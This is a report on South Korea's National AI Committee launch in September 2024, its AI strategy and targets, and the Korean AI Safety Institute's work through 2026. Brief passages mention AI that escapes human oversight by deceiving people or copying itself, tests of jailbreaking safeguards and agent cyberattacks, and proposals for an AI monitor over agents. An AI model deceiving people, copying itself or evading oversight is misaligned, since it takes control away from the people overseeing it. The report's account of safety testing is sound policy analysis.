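# The launch meeting of South Korea's National AI Committee, 26 September 2024

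## From the AI Seoul Summit to a presidential committee, April to September 2024

On 26 September 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea opened and chaired the first meeting of the National AI Committee, a new body under the president to steer the country's AI policy. The meeting declared the aim of making Korea one of the world's top three AI powers by 2027 and set out a national strategy. The strategy included an AI safety institute, a publicly backed body that tests AI systems for dangers, to open that November. The meeting is relevant to AI safety because Korea had promised other governments such an institute four months earlier, as host of an international summit, and was now including it in a programme largely about chips, computing power and growth.

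### The council and the chip plan of April 2024

The committee began as an advisory panel, the AI Strategy High-Level Council, which the Ministry of Science and ICT started on 4 April 2024. The science minister, Lee Jong-ho, and the president of Taejae University, Yeom Jae-ho, chaired it jointly. The ministry already ran separate consultative groups on AI chips, law, ethics and training. According to Smart City Korea's *Government launches 'AI Strategy Highest Level Council'*, the ministry wanted one body to look at the whole field because generative AI was raising questions well outside industry.

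Maeil Business Newspaper's *Korea launches AI Strategy High-Level Consultative Council* reports 23 private members and seven officials, who with the two chairs make up the 32 that Digital Policy Alert counts. The private members included the head of Samsung Electronics' chip division and the chief executives of SK Telecom, KT, Naver and Kakao. One of the council's six subcommittees dealt with ethics and safety. At the first meeting the ministry announced 710.2 billion won ($526 million) of spending on 69 AI projects in 2024. It also presented an estimate, made with the consultants Bain & Company, that generative AI could be worth 310 trillion won to the economy in 2026. South Korea was already aiming to rise from sixth place in the world in AI to the top three.

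Five days later, on 9 April, Yoon met ministers and chip executives and announced an AI-Semiconductor Initiative that would put 9.4 trillion won ($6.94 billion) into AI and AI chips by 2027, plus a 1.4 trillion won fund for AI chip companies. He called the competition in semiconductors "an industrial war and an all-out war between nations", according to BusinessLIVE's *South Korea to invest almost $7bn in AI* (2024). He also promised, for the first time, to raise the new council to a National AI Committee and to oversee it himself. Asia Economy's *'Semiconductor Issue Review Meeting' Hosted* reports that he wanted ministries to use the committee to set priorities for state funding and to find regulations and other obstacles in the industry's way. He spoke of safety as a technology for Korea to develop and as a subject of the coming summit, but did not assign it to the committee.

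A presidential advisory council on science approved the detailed plan on 25 April. At that point the government expected to launch the committee in June, according to Asia Economy's *National Artificial Intelligence Committee Launches in June*. *AI-반도체 이니셔티브(안)* (관계부처 합동, 2024), the ministries' joint text of the initiative, lists AI safety as the third of nine research tasks. From 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT was to develop methods for explaining how a neural network reaches its answers, detecting deepfakes, removing bias, and defending models against attacks such as the theft of their parameters or the poisoning of their training data. It was also to work on alignment, meaning techniques that let people control and correct a highly capable, autonomous AI. One example in the text is using AI to control artificial general intelligence. The ministries justified this work partly as a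 precondition for lasting innovation and a competitive lead. Their three-page list of projects includes the Seoul summit and the committee, but not a safety institute.

### What the AI Seoul Summit agreed

The AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted together on 21 and 22 May 2024, was the second in a series. Britain had held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that urged developers to submit their most advanced models for safety testing. According to the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024*, Yoon and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chaired a session of leaders by video on the first day, and digital ministers met in person on the second.

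The Bletchley summit had focused on safety, and the Seoul summit added innovation and inclusivity. Yoon (2024), in *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, explained innovation as free and open research that would drive growth, and inclusivity as a share in AI's benefits for everyone, whatever their country or income. The Korean government had chosen these themes in advance, since the April initiative lists all three as the summit's priorities. Some critics thought the broader agenda diluted what had made Bletchley unusual among the many diplomatic meetings on AI. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, grants that the criticism "has some merit" and notes that attendance fell, but counts the spread of safety institutes as a substantive result.

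The governments adopted three papers, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reprints in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration and its annex on safety science on 21 May. The next day, 27 countries and the European Union signed a Ministerial Statement. Korea signed all three. The papers mostly express intentions, using verbs such as affirm, support, strive and plan. The leaders support one another's efforts "to create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes and/or other relevant institutions", so a country could satisfy this wording with a research programme and no institute.

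The annex is more specific. In UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders set out to make their countries' methods for studying AI safety compatible, so that evidence gathered in one place can inform policy in another. They list steps that this "may include":

- sharing information about models, including their capabilities, limitations and risks
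- monitoring harms and safety incidents
- exchanging tests and data sets, or building them jointly
- setting up shared technical resources
- promoting good security practices in research

The leaders also say they aim to build an international network among key partners, but the text sets no deadline, budget or membership rule. Nine countries, including Korea, and the European Commission launched such a network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

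The Ministerial Statement contains the strongest language on danger, which complicates the charge of dilution. The ministers recognised that severe risks could come from models that can help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or that can escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. They also wanted testing methods to account for different languages and cultures, which has some practical importance for South Korea, where people mostly do not use AI in English.

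On 20 May, the day before the leaders met, six Korean civil society groups made a joint statement. The digital committee of Lawyers for a Democratic Society (민변 디지털정보위원회) issued it as *인공지능의 위험성으로부터 시민의 안전과 인권을 보호하기 위한 견고한 국제규범을 마련할 것을 한국정부와* (2024). The groups welcomed international discussion of AI's risks but objected to how the hosts had handled it. They said the organisers had not properly disclosed who would take part and had not invited groups critical of the government's AI policy, which in their view undermined "inclusion" from the outset. They wanted a forum open to all countries on equal terms, with developing countries and marginalised people helping to make the rules.

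The groups also objected to the government's approach to AI law in South Korea. The Ministry of Science and ICT said it wanted to prevent abuses such as deepfakes, but it defended the lack of penalties in the AI bill then before parliament, arguing that too much regulation could hold the industry back. The groups called this contradictory and asked the incoming National Assembly for a substantive law. The summit papers did little to address this complaint. The leaders endorsed collaboration with civil society in general terms and left penalties to each country.

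### The promise of a Korean safety institute

When the leaders wrote about AI safety institutes, such bodies had existed for about six months. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes three core functions. The institutes do research, mostly practical work on how to test AI systems. They help write standards, which in Japan and the United States meant developing common procedures and in the European Union meant standards that feed into regulation. They also bring governments together, using their technical knowledge and state backing to build agreement on what the risks are.

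Three countries had AI safety institutes by May 2024. *해외 AI안전연구소 추진 현황과 시사점* (유, 노 and colleagues, 2024), a survey for South Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute, describes their different approaches. Britain created the first institute in its technology ministry in November 2023 and concentrated on testing models itself. In May 2024 it published results for five unnamed large language models. Some answered chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with doctorates, and most gave harmful answers after simple attempts to get round their safeguards. The United States put its institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and formed a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations to work on guidelines. Japan followed in February 2024 with an institute inside a government information-technology agency. Canada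 had announced an institute in April, with a proposed budget of 50 million Canadian dollars, and the European Union intended its AI Office to do the same job.

Yoon added Korea to the list in his opening remarks on 21 May, telling the other leaders that the country planned an institute that would serve as "a node of the global network". It was his first public mention of the plan. Asia Economy's *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year* cited an official in his office, who said the government meant to found it before the end of 2024 as a national research body that would work with universities and with safety centres at companies such as Samsung, SK and Naver. The government was still discussing where to put the institute and how to pay for it. After the ministers' session on 22 May, Lee Jong-ho announced that it would sit in the Electronics and Telecommunications Research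 Institute (ETRI), a state-funded laboratory with headquarters in Daejeon, as Daum News' *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024) reported. Like the United States and Japan, Korea had chosen an existing agency to host its institute, but unlike theirs, Korea's host was a laboratory that develops technology.

The summit most likely turned a line of planned research into a safety institute, gave the institute a place in an international network and set a date for it. The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024) describes the institute as a follow-up to the summit, and the timing supports that, since no institute appears among the April projects and the president promised one at the summit. But the official who spoke to Asia Economy traced the idea to the safety task in the April initiative, so at least the research interest came before the summit.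 Japan and Canada had also decided to set up institutes without hosting a summit, and Korea might well have followed them in time.

### The decree of 30 July

The committee owed much less to Seoul. Yoon had promised it six weeks before the leaders met, and its legal form came from the cabinet, which approved a decree on its establishment and operation on 30 July 2024. Asia Economy's *"Steering AI Policy Direction" Establishment of 'National AI Committee'* gives the terms. The committee could have up to 45 members, with the president as chair and a vice-chair whom he would choose from the private members. He appointed the private members too, for terms of two years, from people with expertise in AI-related fields including economics and the humanities. Ten seats went to ministers and heads of commissions:

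| Area | Ministerial seats |
|---|---|
| Economy and technology | Economy and Finance; Science and ICT; Trade, Industry and Energy |
| Other ministries | Education; Foreign Affairs; Interior and Safety; Culture, Sports and Tourism |
| Commissions | Communications; Personal Information Protection; Digital Platform Government |

The president's senior secretary for science and technology served as the committee's secretary, and a deputy director of the National Security Office also had a seat. The April council merged into the new committee.

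The decree gave the committee the power to deliberate on and coordinate AI policy. Its remit covered the main policies, strategy for research and investment, infrastructure such as data centres, regulatory reform, the spread of ethical principles, and responses to the changes that AI brings to education, work and the economy. The list does not include safety testing; the closest subject is ethics. The committee also had less authority than the body that replaced it in 2025. According to a comparison in the law firm Shin & Kim's *'AI 컨트롤타워' 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025), the successor's new powers include settling policy between ministries and checking whether they carry it out. The same comparison shows that the labour minister joined only in 2025, so the first committee was to consider AI's effects on work without that minister as a member.

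Yoo (2024), in *South Korea's upgraded AI-committee plan underscores intention to boost innovation, industries*, written for the regulatory news service MLex, took the decree as a sign that the government intended to treat AI as a chance to revive the economy, in keeping with Korea's stated preference for supporting industry over strict rules. Yoon's meeting with the Stanford computer scientist Andrew Ng on the day of the decree fits that reading. In a keynote speech at the May summit, Ng had warned that everyone would lose if regulation succeeded, because access to AI would shrink. Ng was invited to join the committee's global advisory group, according to Ramage, in *Timeline of the South Korean Government's AI Efforts*.

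Ramage also mistakenly dates the committee's first meeting to 30 July, the day the cabinet approved the decree. The Ministry of Science and ICT still had to find the members. The government had already missed its planned June launch and was now aiming for late August or early September. The committee first met on 26 September.

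## The meeting of 26 September 2024 and the strategy it announced

The government held the meeting at the Four Seasons Hotel in central Seoul, where Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, had beaten the professional player Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. The official briefing, the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024), mentions the match in its opening lines. About 50 people attended the opening ceremony, according to Daum News' *Korea Inc. to invest W65tr in AI in 4 years* (2024), a Korea Herald report. Yoon handed letters of appointment to the leading members and gave a speech. The committee then heard four presentations and held a discussion.

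### The members

The committee started with 43 members, two fewer than the decree allowed. Daum News' *Korean companies pledge to invest 65 trillion won in AI*, which comes from the Korea JoongAng Daily, gives the breakdown: Yoon himself, 30 private members, the ten ministers and heads of commissions, and two presidential officials, one responsible for science and the other for national security. As vice-chair Yoon appointed Yeom Jae-ho, the university president who had co-chaired the April council. Five subcommittees divided up the work:

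| Subcommittee | Chair |
|---|---|
| Technology and Innovation | Cho Sung-bae, professor of computer science, Yonsei University |
| Industry and Public Sector | Go Jin, former chair of the presidential committee on digital government |
| Talent and Infrastructure | Kim Sun, professor of computer engineering, Seoul National University |
| Law and Regulation | Kang Min-goo, head of the law firm Doul |
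| Safety and Trust | Oh Hye-yeon, professor of computer science, KAIST |

The briefing names only six of the thirty private members, Yeom and these five. Four of the six worked at universities, and the briefing links none of them to a civil society group. Civil society groups had complained in May that the organisers of the AI Seoul Summit shut them out. Neither the briefing nor the newspaper reports of the day list the other 24 members, so it is unclear from these sources how many of the thirty came from companies, universities or civil society.

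### Yoon's speech and the agenda

Yoon declared a "national all-out effort" to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers by 2027. Asia Business Daily's *Yoon "Leap to Top 3 AI Powers by 2027"* has the longest English account of what he said. He said that foreign heads of state kept naming AI, biotechnology and quantum technology to him as the three game changers, and that AI mattered most because it would raise output in so many other industries. He also said that experts around the world counted six AI powers: the United States, China, Singapore, France, the United Kingdom and South Korea, so entering the top three was "not impossible". His main argument was that Korea had become a leader in information technology when companies and the state worked together, and that they could do it again.

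He also spoke about the harms of fake news, which he called a threat to liberal democracy, of deepfakes that violate people's rights, and of the gap between people with and without digital technology. He said the government was already acting against deepfakes. Accounts of the speech do not mention AI that helps people make weapons or that escapes human control, although Korea had endorsed a statement on both risks four months earlier.

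Yoon treated copyright and privacy law mainly as something to reform. He wanted the rules to protect their core values without hindering innovation. Developers train AI systems on large amounts of text, images and personal data, so these laws affect what a Korean company can build and at what cost.

Yeom opened the working meeting with a talk on the committee's vision and mission. Yoo Sang-im, who had succeeded Lee Jong-ho as science minister, then presented the direction of the national strategy. Kwak Noh-jung, chief executive of the memory-chip maker SK hynix, followed with the private sector's investment plans and its requests to the government. Park Sung-taek, vice minister of trade, industry and energy, spoke last, on bringing AI into industry. The discussion afterwards covered support for private investment, infrastructure and skilled people, the spread of AI through the country, AI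 safety and security, and disputes over data, copyright and privacy.

### The strategy and its numbers

Yoo's paper was strictly a "policy direction" that preceded the strategy itself. According to the summary of the Ministry of Science and ICT's text in *2024년 국내외 인공지능 산업 동향 연구* (이, 유 and colleagues, 2025), the committee was to turn the direction into specific tasks, use these to write the National AI Strategy, and carry it out. The ministry had thus settled the main numbers before the committee's first discussion.

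At the centre of the text are four "flagship projects" for government and companies to pursue together:

1. Expand the country's computing power, partly through a National AI Computing Center, and help Korean AI chips reach the market.
2. Support 65 trillion won of private investment in AI from 2024 to 2027.
3. Spread AI through industry, public services, society, the regions and defence.
4. Build up capability in AI safety and security early, and so lead the international governance of AI.

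Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Administration "Securing 10 AI Unicorns and 200,000 Talents by 2030"* gives further figures. A unicorn is a private start-up worth at least a billion dollars.

| Aim | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| World ranking in AI | Top three | 2027 |
| Computing power | More than 15 times the existing level, to over two exaflops | None in these accounts |
| National AI Computing Center | Up to 2 trillion won ($1.5 billion), public and private | None in these accounts |
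| Private investment | 65 trillion won ($48.9 billion) | 2024 to 2027 |
| Adoption of AI | 70% in industry, 95% in the public sector | 2030 |
| AI unicorns | 10 | 2030 |
| People with AI skills | 200,000, up from 51,000 in 2023 | 2030 |
| Economic effect | 310 trillion won | 2026 |
| Plans for particular fields | 8 industries and 18 public services | None in these accounts |
| AI safety institute | Opening | November 2024 |
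| AI Basic Act | Passage | End of 2024 |

The eight industries included manufacturing, finance and medicine. The public side took in AI textbooks for schools and AI in the health system.

Besides the flagship projects, the ministry set out four broader areas of policy. For start-ups and talent, it promised easier mergers and acquisitions and better training. For technology and infrastructure, it listed joint research on AI chips with leading countries, AI that runs directly on phones and appliances, faster networks, and a special law to expand the power grid. Inclusion and fairness covered a Digital Inclusion Act, fair competition, and measures against discrimination and breaches of privacy. The last area, global leadership, included basic legal work to decide who is responsible for an AI system's actions and to protect individuals and vulnerable groups from automated decisions.

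Under technology and infrastructure, the ministry wanted to loosen the rules on personal data to help new industries, and under inclusion and fairness, it wanted to prevent the misuse of such data. These aims can be compatible, but the summary by 이 and colleagues does not show how the ministry planned to resolve conflicts between them.

### How solid the targets were

The computing target was two exaflops, or two billion billion arithmetic operations per second, which was to be 15 times the existing level. The president's office equated this with 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Daum News' *Korea sets goal to become one of top three AI leaders* (2024), a Maeil Business Newspaper report. Korea was therefore starting from the equivalent of about 2,000 such chips. The conversion implies about 67 trillion operations per second for each chip, which is Nvidia's rating for fairly precise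 arithmetic. Developers mostly train AI models with less precise arithmetic, at which an H100 runs more than ten times as fast, so the number of chips is a better guide to what Korea would gain than the number of exaflops.

The centre was also meant to create demand for Korean chips. The ministry wanted it to use neural processing units, which are designed for neural network calculations, and memory chips that do part of the calculation themselves. The Korea Herald report on Daum News describes two centres with a combined capacity of two exaflops, but the president's briefing and the other newspapers describe only one centre.

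Korea had no AI unicorns, according to 2024 data from the research firm CB Insights cited in 중소벤처기업부's *AI 스타트업 육성을 통한 AI 활용 확산방안* (2025). The paper, which the Ministry of SMEs and Startups put before the committee in February 2025, set an interim goal of five by 2027.

The target for skilled people meant almost quadrupling their number in seven years, and some were to come from abroad. At a separate briefing on the day of the meeting, Justice Minister Park Sung-jae announced a "Top-Tier" visa for highly qualified people in AI, robotics and similar fields. The visa was to start in the first quarter of 2025 and would allow them to bring their families.

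The adoption targets are harder to judge. The summary of the ministry's text gives no starting level and doesn't define adoption, which could range from staff sometimes using a chatbot to a company rebuilding a production line around AI.

The 310 trillion won figure was the least solid of them. It came from April's Bain & Company study and assumed that Korea would successfully introduce AI throughout its economy. Smart City Korea divides it into 123 trillion won a year in extra sales from new products and 185 trillion won a year in savings from efficiency and automation, so about 60 percent of the benefit was lower costs. The ministry estimated that annual growth could be 1.8 percentage points higher if the extra sales fed through to GDP. In September it said the strategy would create the 310 trillion won by 2026, four years before the strategy's 2030 deadline for 70 percent of industry to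 adopt AI.

### The 65 trillion won

Companies were to supply 65 trillion won, about seven times the 9.4 trillion won that the government had promised in April for AI and AI chips by 2027. Park Sang-wook, the president's senior secretary for science and technology, announced the companies' total at a press briefing on the day of the meeting, and newspapers called it a pledge.

None of the accounts breaks the total down by company, year or purpose, so it is unclear how much was for data centres, chip factories or research, or whether SK hynix's plans made up a large share. The accounts also do not separate new commitments from old ones. The period began with 2024, which was almost three-quarters over by the meeting, so at least some of the spending had started before the committee existed. The government probably added up plans that companies already had. No account identifies any part of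 the sum as a response to the committee's launch.

Part of what the government offered in exchange was still under discussion. Park spoke of special tax incentives, and the Korea Herald reported that investing companies would "likely" get them. The ministry was more cautious and planned to review tax support and expand state-backed finance, for example through large funds. The Financial Services Commission had already announced some of that finance in July: 3 trillion won of low-interest loans for AI and a 500 billion won fund, as 이 and colleagues record. The state-owned Korea Development Bank was to put 150 billion won into the fund and raise the rest from private investors.

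### What "top three" meant

The goal of joining the global "G3" predated the committee. Lee Jong-ho had spoken of it when the April council opened, according to Asia Business Daily's *Launch of Public-Private-Academic Joint 'AI Strategy Supreme Threat Council'*. PACST, the presidential advisory council on science, published a vision for the April chip initiative that used the same label. The plan was to reach the G3 through AI chips, AI on devices, and information and communication services, fields in which Korea was already strong.

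Yoon did not name the experts behind his list of six countries. The most likely source is the Global AI Index by Tortoise Media, a British news company, which published a new edition about a week before the meeting. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia maintains lead in AI government strategy* lists the top six countries in that edition, which are the six that Yoon named, with only Britain and France swapped. South Korea was sixth. The index covers 83 countries and has three parts, called implementation, innovation and investment. Security Informed (2024) explains that the index combines measures of a country's total capacity with measures relative to its population and economy, which probably helps a small, rich country such as Singapore.

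Which countries South Korea had to overtake depends on the index. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, published its own ranking of 36 countries later in 2024. Its *Global AI Power Rankings* puts South Korea seventh and Britain third. Singapore, third on the Tortoise index, was tenth on Stanford's, according to ABC News' *US ahead in AI innovation, easily surpassing China in Stanford's new ranking*. The United States and China lead both lists, so in practice Korea was aiming for third place. To reach it, Korea had to overtake Singapore, Britain and France on the Tortoise index, and Britain, India, the United Arab Emirates and France on Stanford's.

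Neither the briefing nor the newspaper reports name an index that the government would use to judge the result. The 2027 deadline therefore committed the government to little, since it could later choose whichever ranking looked best.

### Safety and industry

Safety had a definite but minor place in both the text and the agenda, with one of the four flagship projects, one of the five subcommittees and one of the discussion topics. The plan's two earliest deadlines were for the safety institute and the AI Basic Act, through which the ministry wanted to balance AI development with safety and trust. The government could largely set up the institute itself, but it needed parliament to pass the law, and the opposition controlled parliament, as MLex's *South Korea to set up AI safety institute by November* (2024) noted.

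However, none of the four presentations was about safety, while Kwak and Park Sung-taek both spoke about business. The ministry also set targets for chips, investment, start-ups, skilled people and the use of AI, but the published summaries give no budget for the safety project and no measure of its success. The project's stated purpose, to make Korea a leader in global governance, was partly about national standing.

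The government also described the institute in two ways. The ministry called it a national body that would respond systematically to the risks of AI. The president's office said it would specialise in AI-related crimes such as deepfakes, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily's account on Daum News. That role is much narrower than the one the leaders had discussed in Seoul. The office may have chosen deepfakes as an example voters would recognise, since Yoon had dwelt on them in his speech.

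Most of the press treated the launch as a story about money and national rank. The Korea Herald and the Korea JoongAng Daily led with the 65 trillion won, Maeil with the top-three goal, and Asia Business Daily with the unicorns and the 200,000 skilled people. The Korea Herald and Maeil reports leave out the safety institute. MLex, which writes for lawyers and companies that follow regulation, instead led its summary that morning with the institute and the law. But by early evening in Seoul it had also published an analysis, *South Korea declares 'all-out' effort to be a world AI leader* (Yoo, 2024), which described the government as "prioritizing industry promotion".

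## The AI safety institute, from promise to practice

By the end of the AI Seoul Summit, Korea had promised to set up a safety institute within ETRI in 2024. The September meeting set a November deadline and included the institute in the national strategy. It did not settle whether the institute would specialise in crimes such as deepfakes, as the president's office had suggested, or address AI risks in general, as the Ministry of Science and ICT wanted.

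In a report from the state's software policy institute that same month, 유, 노 and colleagues favoured the broader role. They expected the new institute to build its own test data, benchmarks and evaluation platform, study the hidden abilities of advanced models, and advise on who should be liable after an accident. Deepfakes were one of several misuses they listed. They recommended a legal basis for the institute, partly so that it could recruit good people from the private sector. They also thought a top-level body such as the National AI Committee should develop safety policy, in line with the national strategy and with foreign rules like the European Union's AI Act.

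### The design of October 2024

The ministry published its design for the institute on 18 October 2024, at a meeting of the Information and Communication Strategy Committee, whose 25 members include the prime minister. Officials had visited Britain, the United States and Japan to study their institutes, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. The institute would be a unit of ETRI, but with its own offices in Pangyo, just south of Seoul. It would have three divisions, for policy, evaluation and technology. Ten ETRI employees and some staff on loan from other organisations would run it at first, and about twenty new people would join from 2025.

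The ministry gave the institute three goals:

- to improve the scientific understanding of AI safety
- to develop safety policy and a national system for safety
- to help Korean AI companies make their products safe

The plan mentions deepfakes only as an example of the risks that the institute's research should cover, so the ministry's description had prevailed. The third goal gave the institute the roles of looking for faults in Korean companies' models and helping those companies succeed, which can conflict.

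### The opening and the consortium

The institute (Korea AISI) opened on 27 November 2024. Its first director was Kim Myuhng-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University. Yeom Jae-ho, the National AI Committee's vice-chair, and Oh Hye-yeon, who chaired its Safety and Trust subcommittee, attended the ceremony. Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub* lists both among the guests.

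The institute's remit now covered technical failures such as bias and false answers, misuse such as hacking and deepfakes, and loss of control. Asia Business Daily gave AI that copies itself and superintelligence as examples of loss of control.

Kim said at the ceremony that the institute would support Korean companies "rather than working as a regulatory body", The Korea Times reported. Its task was to reduce risks that might hold them back in world markets. He had already talked to European officials about exempting Korean companies from some European rules if they complied with Korean law. Korea AISI's mission statement likewise covers both evaluating the risks of AI and helping Korean companies compete and expand abroad.

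On the same day, 24 companies, universities and research bodies joined the institute in an AI safety consortium. They included Naver, KT, Kakao, Seoul National University, KAIST and Korea University. They signed a memorandum on joint policy research, evaluation and technical development. Newspaper accounts mention no duty to hand over models for testing. The consortium gave the institute a working relationship with the main Korean developers, but on terms they could easily accept.

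Kim had come almost straight from San Francisco, where the international network of safety institutes had launched the week before. Korea planned agreements with Britain, the United States, Canada, Singapore and Japan to exchange technology, staff and policy ideas. It also decided to work with Japan and Singapore to study why an AI system answers the same question differently in different languages and cultural settings. This was a sensible choice for a small institute, because the largest developers work mainly in English and are less likely to find faults that appear only in Korean.

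Criticism of the institute's size began on opening day. Asia Business Daily reported that it had eight people from ETRI, two fewer than planned in October, and expected to have 18 by January and eventually about 30. The British institute had about 130, some of whom reportedly earned as much as 200 million won a year. The newspaper blamed the shortage on the decision to put the institute under ETRI, and doubted that so few people could both strengthen international cooperation and support AI safety thoroughly.

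### What the institute has tested

In an interview with ZDNet Korea on 19 November 2026, shortly before the institute's second anniversary, Kim named its main achievement as the ability to look for dangers before an AI service goes into use. He gave four examples of its work:

- a safety evaluation for the government's project to develop Korean foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other services
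- a part in the assessment of AI at Kakao before the company put it to use
- a similar part at the National Assembly
- joint research with a Singaporean institute on testing the safety of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by running programs and using other services

Kim gave no results for any of the four and did not say whether a developer had changed or delayed a model because of the institute's findings. His examples are evidence that the institute has found work, but little evidence of how good its tests are. Other institutes have published more detail on particular tests. Britain's reported on five models in May 2024, six months after it opened. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in July 2026.

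The evaluators run models themselves. According to 김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, they check whether a model can help with hacking, whether it gives out dangerous biological information, and whether users can get round the developer's safeguards. A reporter for the Electronic Times who visited the institute, 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, writes that it tests both Korean and foreign models and examines how agents behave when they act on their own. Staff showed the reporter a software platform for these evaluations.

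Kim said in November that the same system can get different safety results in English and Korean, so a good score abroad does not show that it is safe for Korean users. This is the practical case for a national institute, and it follows from the research that Korea planned with Japan and Singapore in 2024.

He also described how agents are changing the tests. Evaluators can grade a chatbot's answers to a fixed list of questions, but they can't learn much this way about what an agent will do. They have to give the agent tools and a task in a simulated environment and watch it work through to the end. A cybersecurity test, for example, now has to cover a whole attack rather than separate puzzles. The AI has to find a weakness, get into the system and reach its target. Such runs take longer and evaluators have to repeat them, so the tests use more computing power.

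Korea has remained in the international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and compared tools and open problems in testing agents. They also completed their first joint guidance on good practice in evaluation, according to the British AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Kim wants other countries to recognise Korean test results, so that companies need not repeat similar tests in each market. The leaders at the Seoul summit had set out to make their methods compatible, and recognition would give companies a direct benefit from that. But other institutes would have to trust Korea's tests, which is hard unless Korea publishes them in some detail.

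### Access to models

Kim wants the institute to test new models before their developers release them. His main unsolved problem is that companies do not grant access just because the institute wants it. He thinks Korea has to win it through diplomacy and new rules while improving its own skills.

The Seoul summit had produced the Seoul AI Business Pledge, which might have helped. Fourteen Korean and foreign companies signed it, and 유, 노 and colleagues list taking account of feedback from AI safety institutes among its commitments. But the pledge was voluntary, and a company can take account of feedback without giving outsiders access to an unreleased model.

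Britain's institute has no legal power to demand models either. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it relies on the goodwill of the leading developers, and that this arrangement has come under threat. The institute has still tested models before release and found dozens of vulnerabilities. This suggests that an institute can get access without a law if developers value its work. Korea AISI is probably in a weaker position, because it has far fewer testers and most of the leading developers are American.

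The institute could not stop a release even with full access. Kim said it supplies evidence, while companies and the government decide whether to launch a model or restrict a dangerous function. This is consistent with what he said on opening day, but his emphasis has changed. He spoke mostly about helping companies abroad in 2024, and two years later he spoke at length about people harmed through a task that someone else gave to an AI agent.

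For such cases, he proposed that a person approve any step that is hard to reverse, such as deleting important files or spending money. He also proposed that a second AI system monitor the agent, because people cannot follow everything it does across several programs. Developers would keep logs of an agent's instructions and actions, so that investigators can tell whether the user or the system was at fault. He also called for procedures to bring information to Korea about accidents abroad that affect Korean users.

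Some of this work has begun. On 12 November 2026 the ministry and the institute started a scheme in which 80 members of the public report errors and dangerous behaviour in AI systems. The institute checks the reports, uses them in its research and passes them on to the companies. It hopes to open a website in early 2027 where anyone can submit reports. It has also asked the government for a shared test site, cut off from outside networks, where Korean companies could try out risky systems.

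### Six evaluators

The institute's size became a political issue in the autumn of 2026. On 28 September, Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026) compared South Korea's six safety evaluators with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States. The figures come from documents that Lee Jeong-heon, a lawmaker from the governing Democratic Party, obtained from the ministry and the institute, and from the British institute's published information about itself.

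Comparing Korea's six staff with Britain's 200 is misleading, as 김's fuller account shows. Korea's six are the technical staff of one office, which has seven people including a specialist in law and standards. The figure excludes the policy and technology divisions. Britain's 200 are its institute's entire staff, more than 100 of them technical. Some of those may do research rather than test models, so even comparing six with 100 could overstate the difference.

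| Country | Staff in 2026 | Planned staff | Budget in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 6 technical evaluators | None reported | 8.9 billion won |
| United Kingdom | About 200 in all, over 100 of them technical | None reported | About 121.6 billion won |
| United States | 34 | 80 | About 23.2 billion won |
| Japan | 31 | 60 by the end of 2026, later about 200 | Over 80 billion won, after a supplementary budget |

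The budgets support Lee's general point better than the headline does. Britain spends almost 14 times as much as Korea, and the United States more than two and a half times as much. Japan is the most informative comparison because it also put its institute inside an existing agency and opened it only nine months before Korea's. The Japanese figure may cover more than the institute itself, but Japan plans rapid growth.

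Korea AISI also has little computing power. It runs AI models on five graphics-processor servers, two of which it rents from a private cloud company. Lee's office said this is not enough to test the largest models properly, or models without safeguards. The British institute has priority access to national computing resources worth £1.5 billion.

Kim told ZDNet Korea in September that Britain was furthest ahead in evaluation and that Korea was building up its capacity to catch up. In November he said the institute could not do every test itself. Testing whether a model helps people make dangerous chemicals takes different expertise from testing whether it is addictive for teenagers, so he wanted specialist companies to take on particular fields with the institute's help. This would relieve the shortage, but Korea would first have to train the specialists.

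Lee raised the matter again on 20 October, at a parliamentary audit at KAIST, and asked for more staff. The comparison was even looser this time. According to 정 (2026), in *[2026 국감] '더도 말고 덜도 말고 딱 알맞은⋯' 정책 찾아야*, Lee said that 200 people in Britain were doing the work that six did in Korea.

### Independence and money

Lee proposes amending the AI Basic Act, which gave the institute its legal basis, to make the institute independent of ETRI and give it control of its own budget and hiring. Lee argues that the present structure makes it hard to recruit specialists and to evaluate models independently. The argument about recruitment is close to the criticism from opening day, and freedom to set pay could well help. The argument about evaluation has some force because ETRI develops technology itself, although Lee gave no example of ETRI interfering in a test. Independence alone would not solve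 the problem of access, which depends on the developers.

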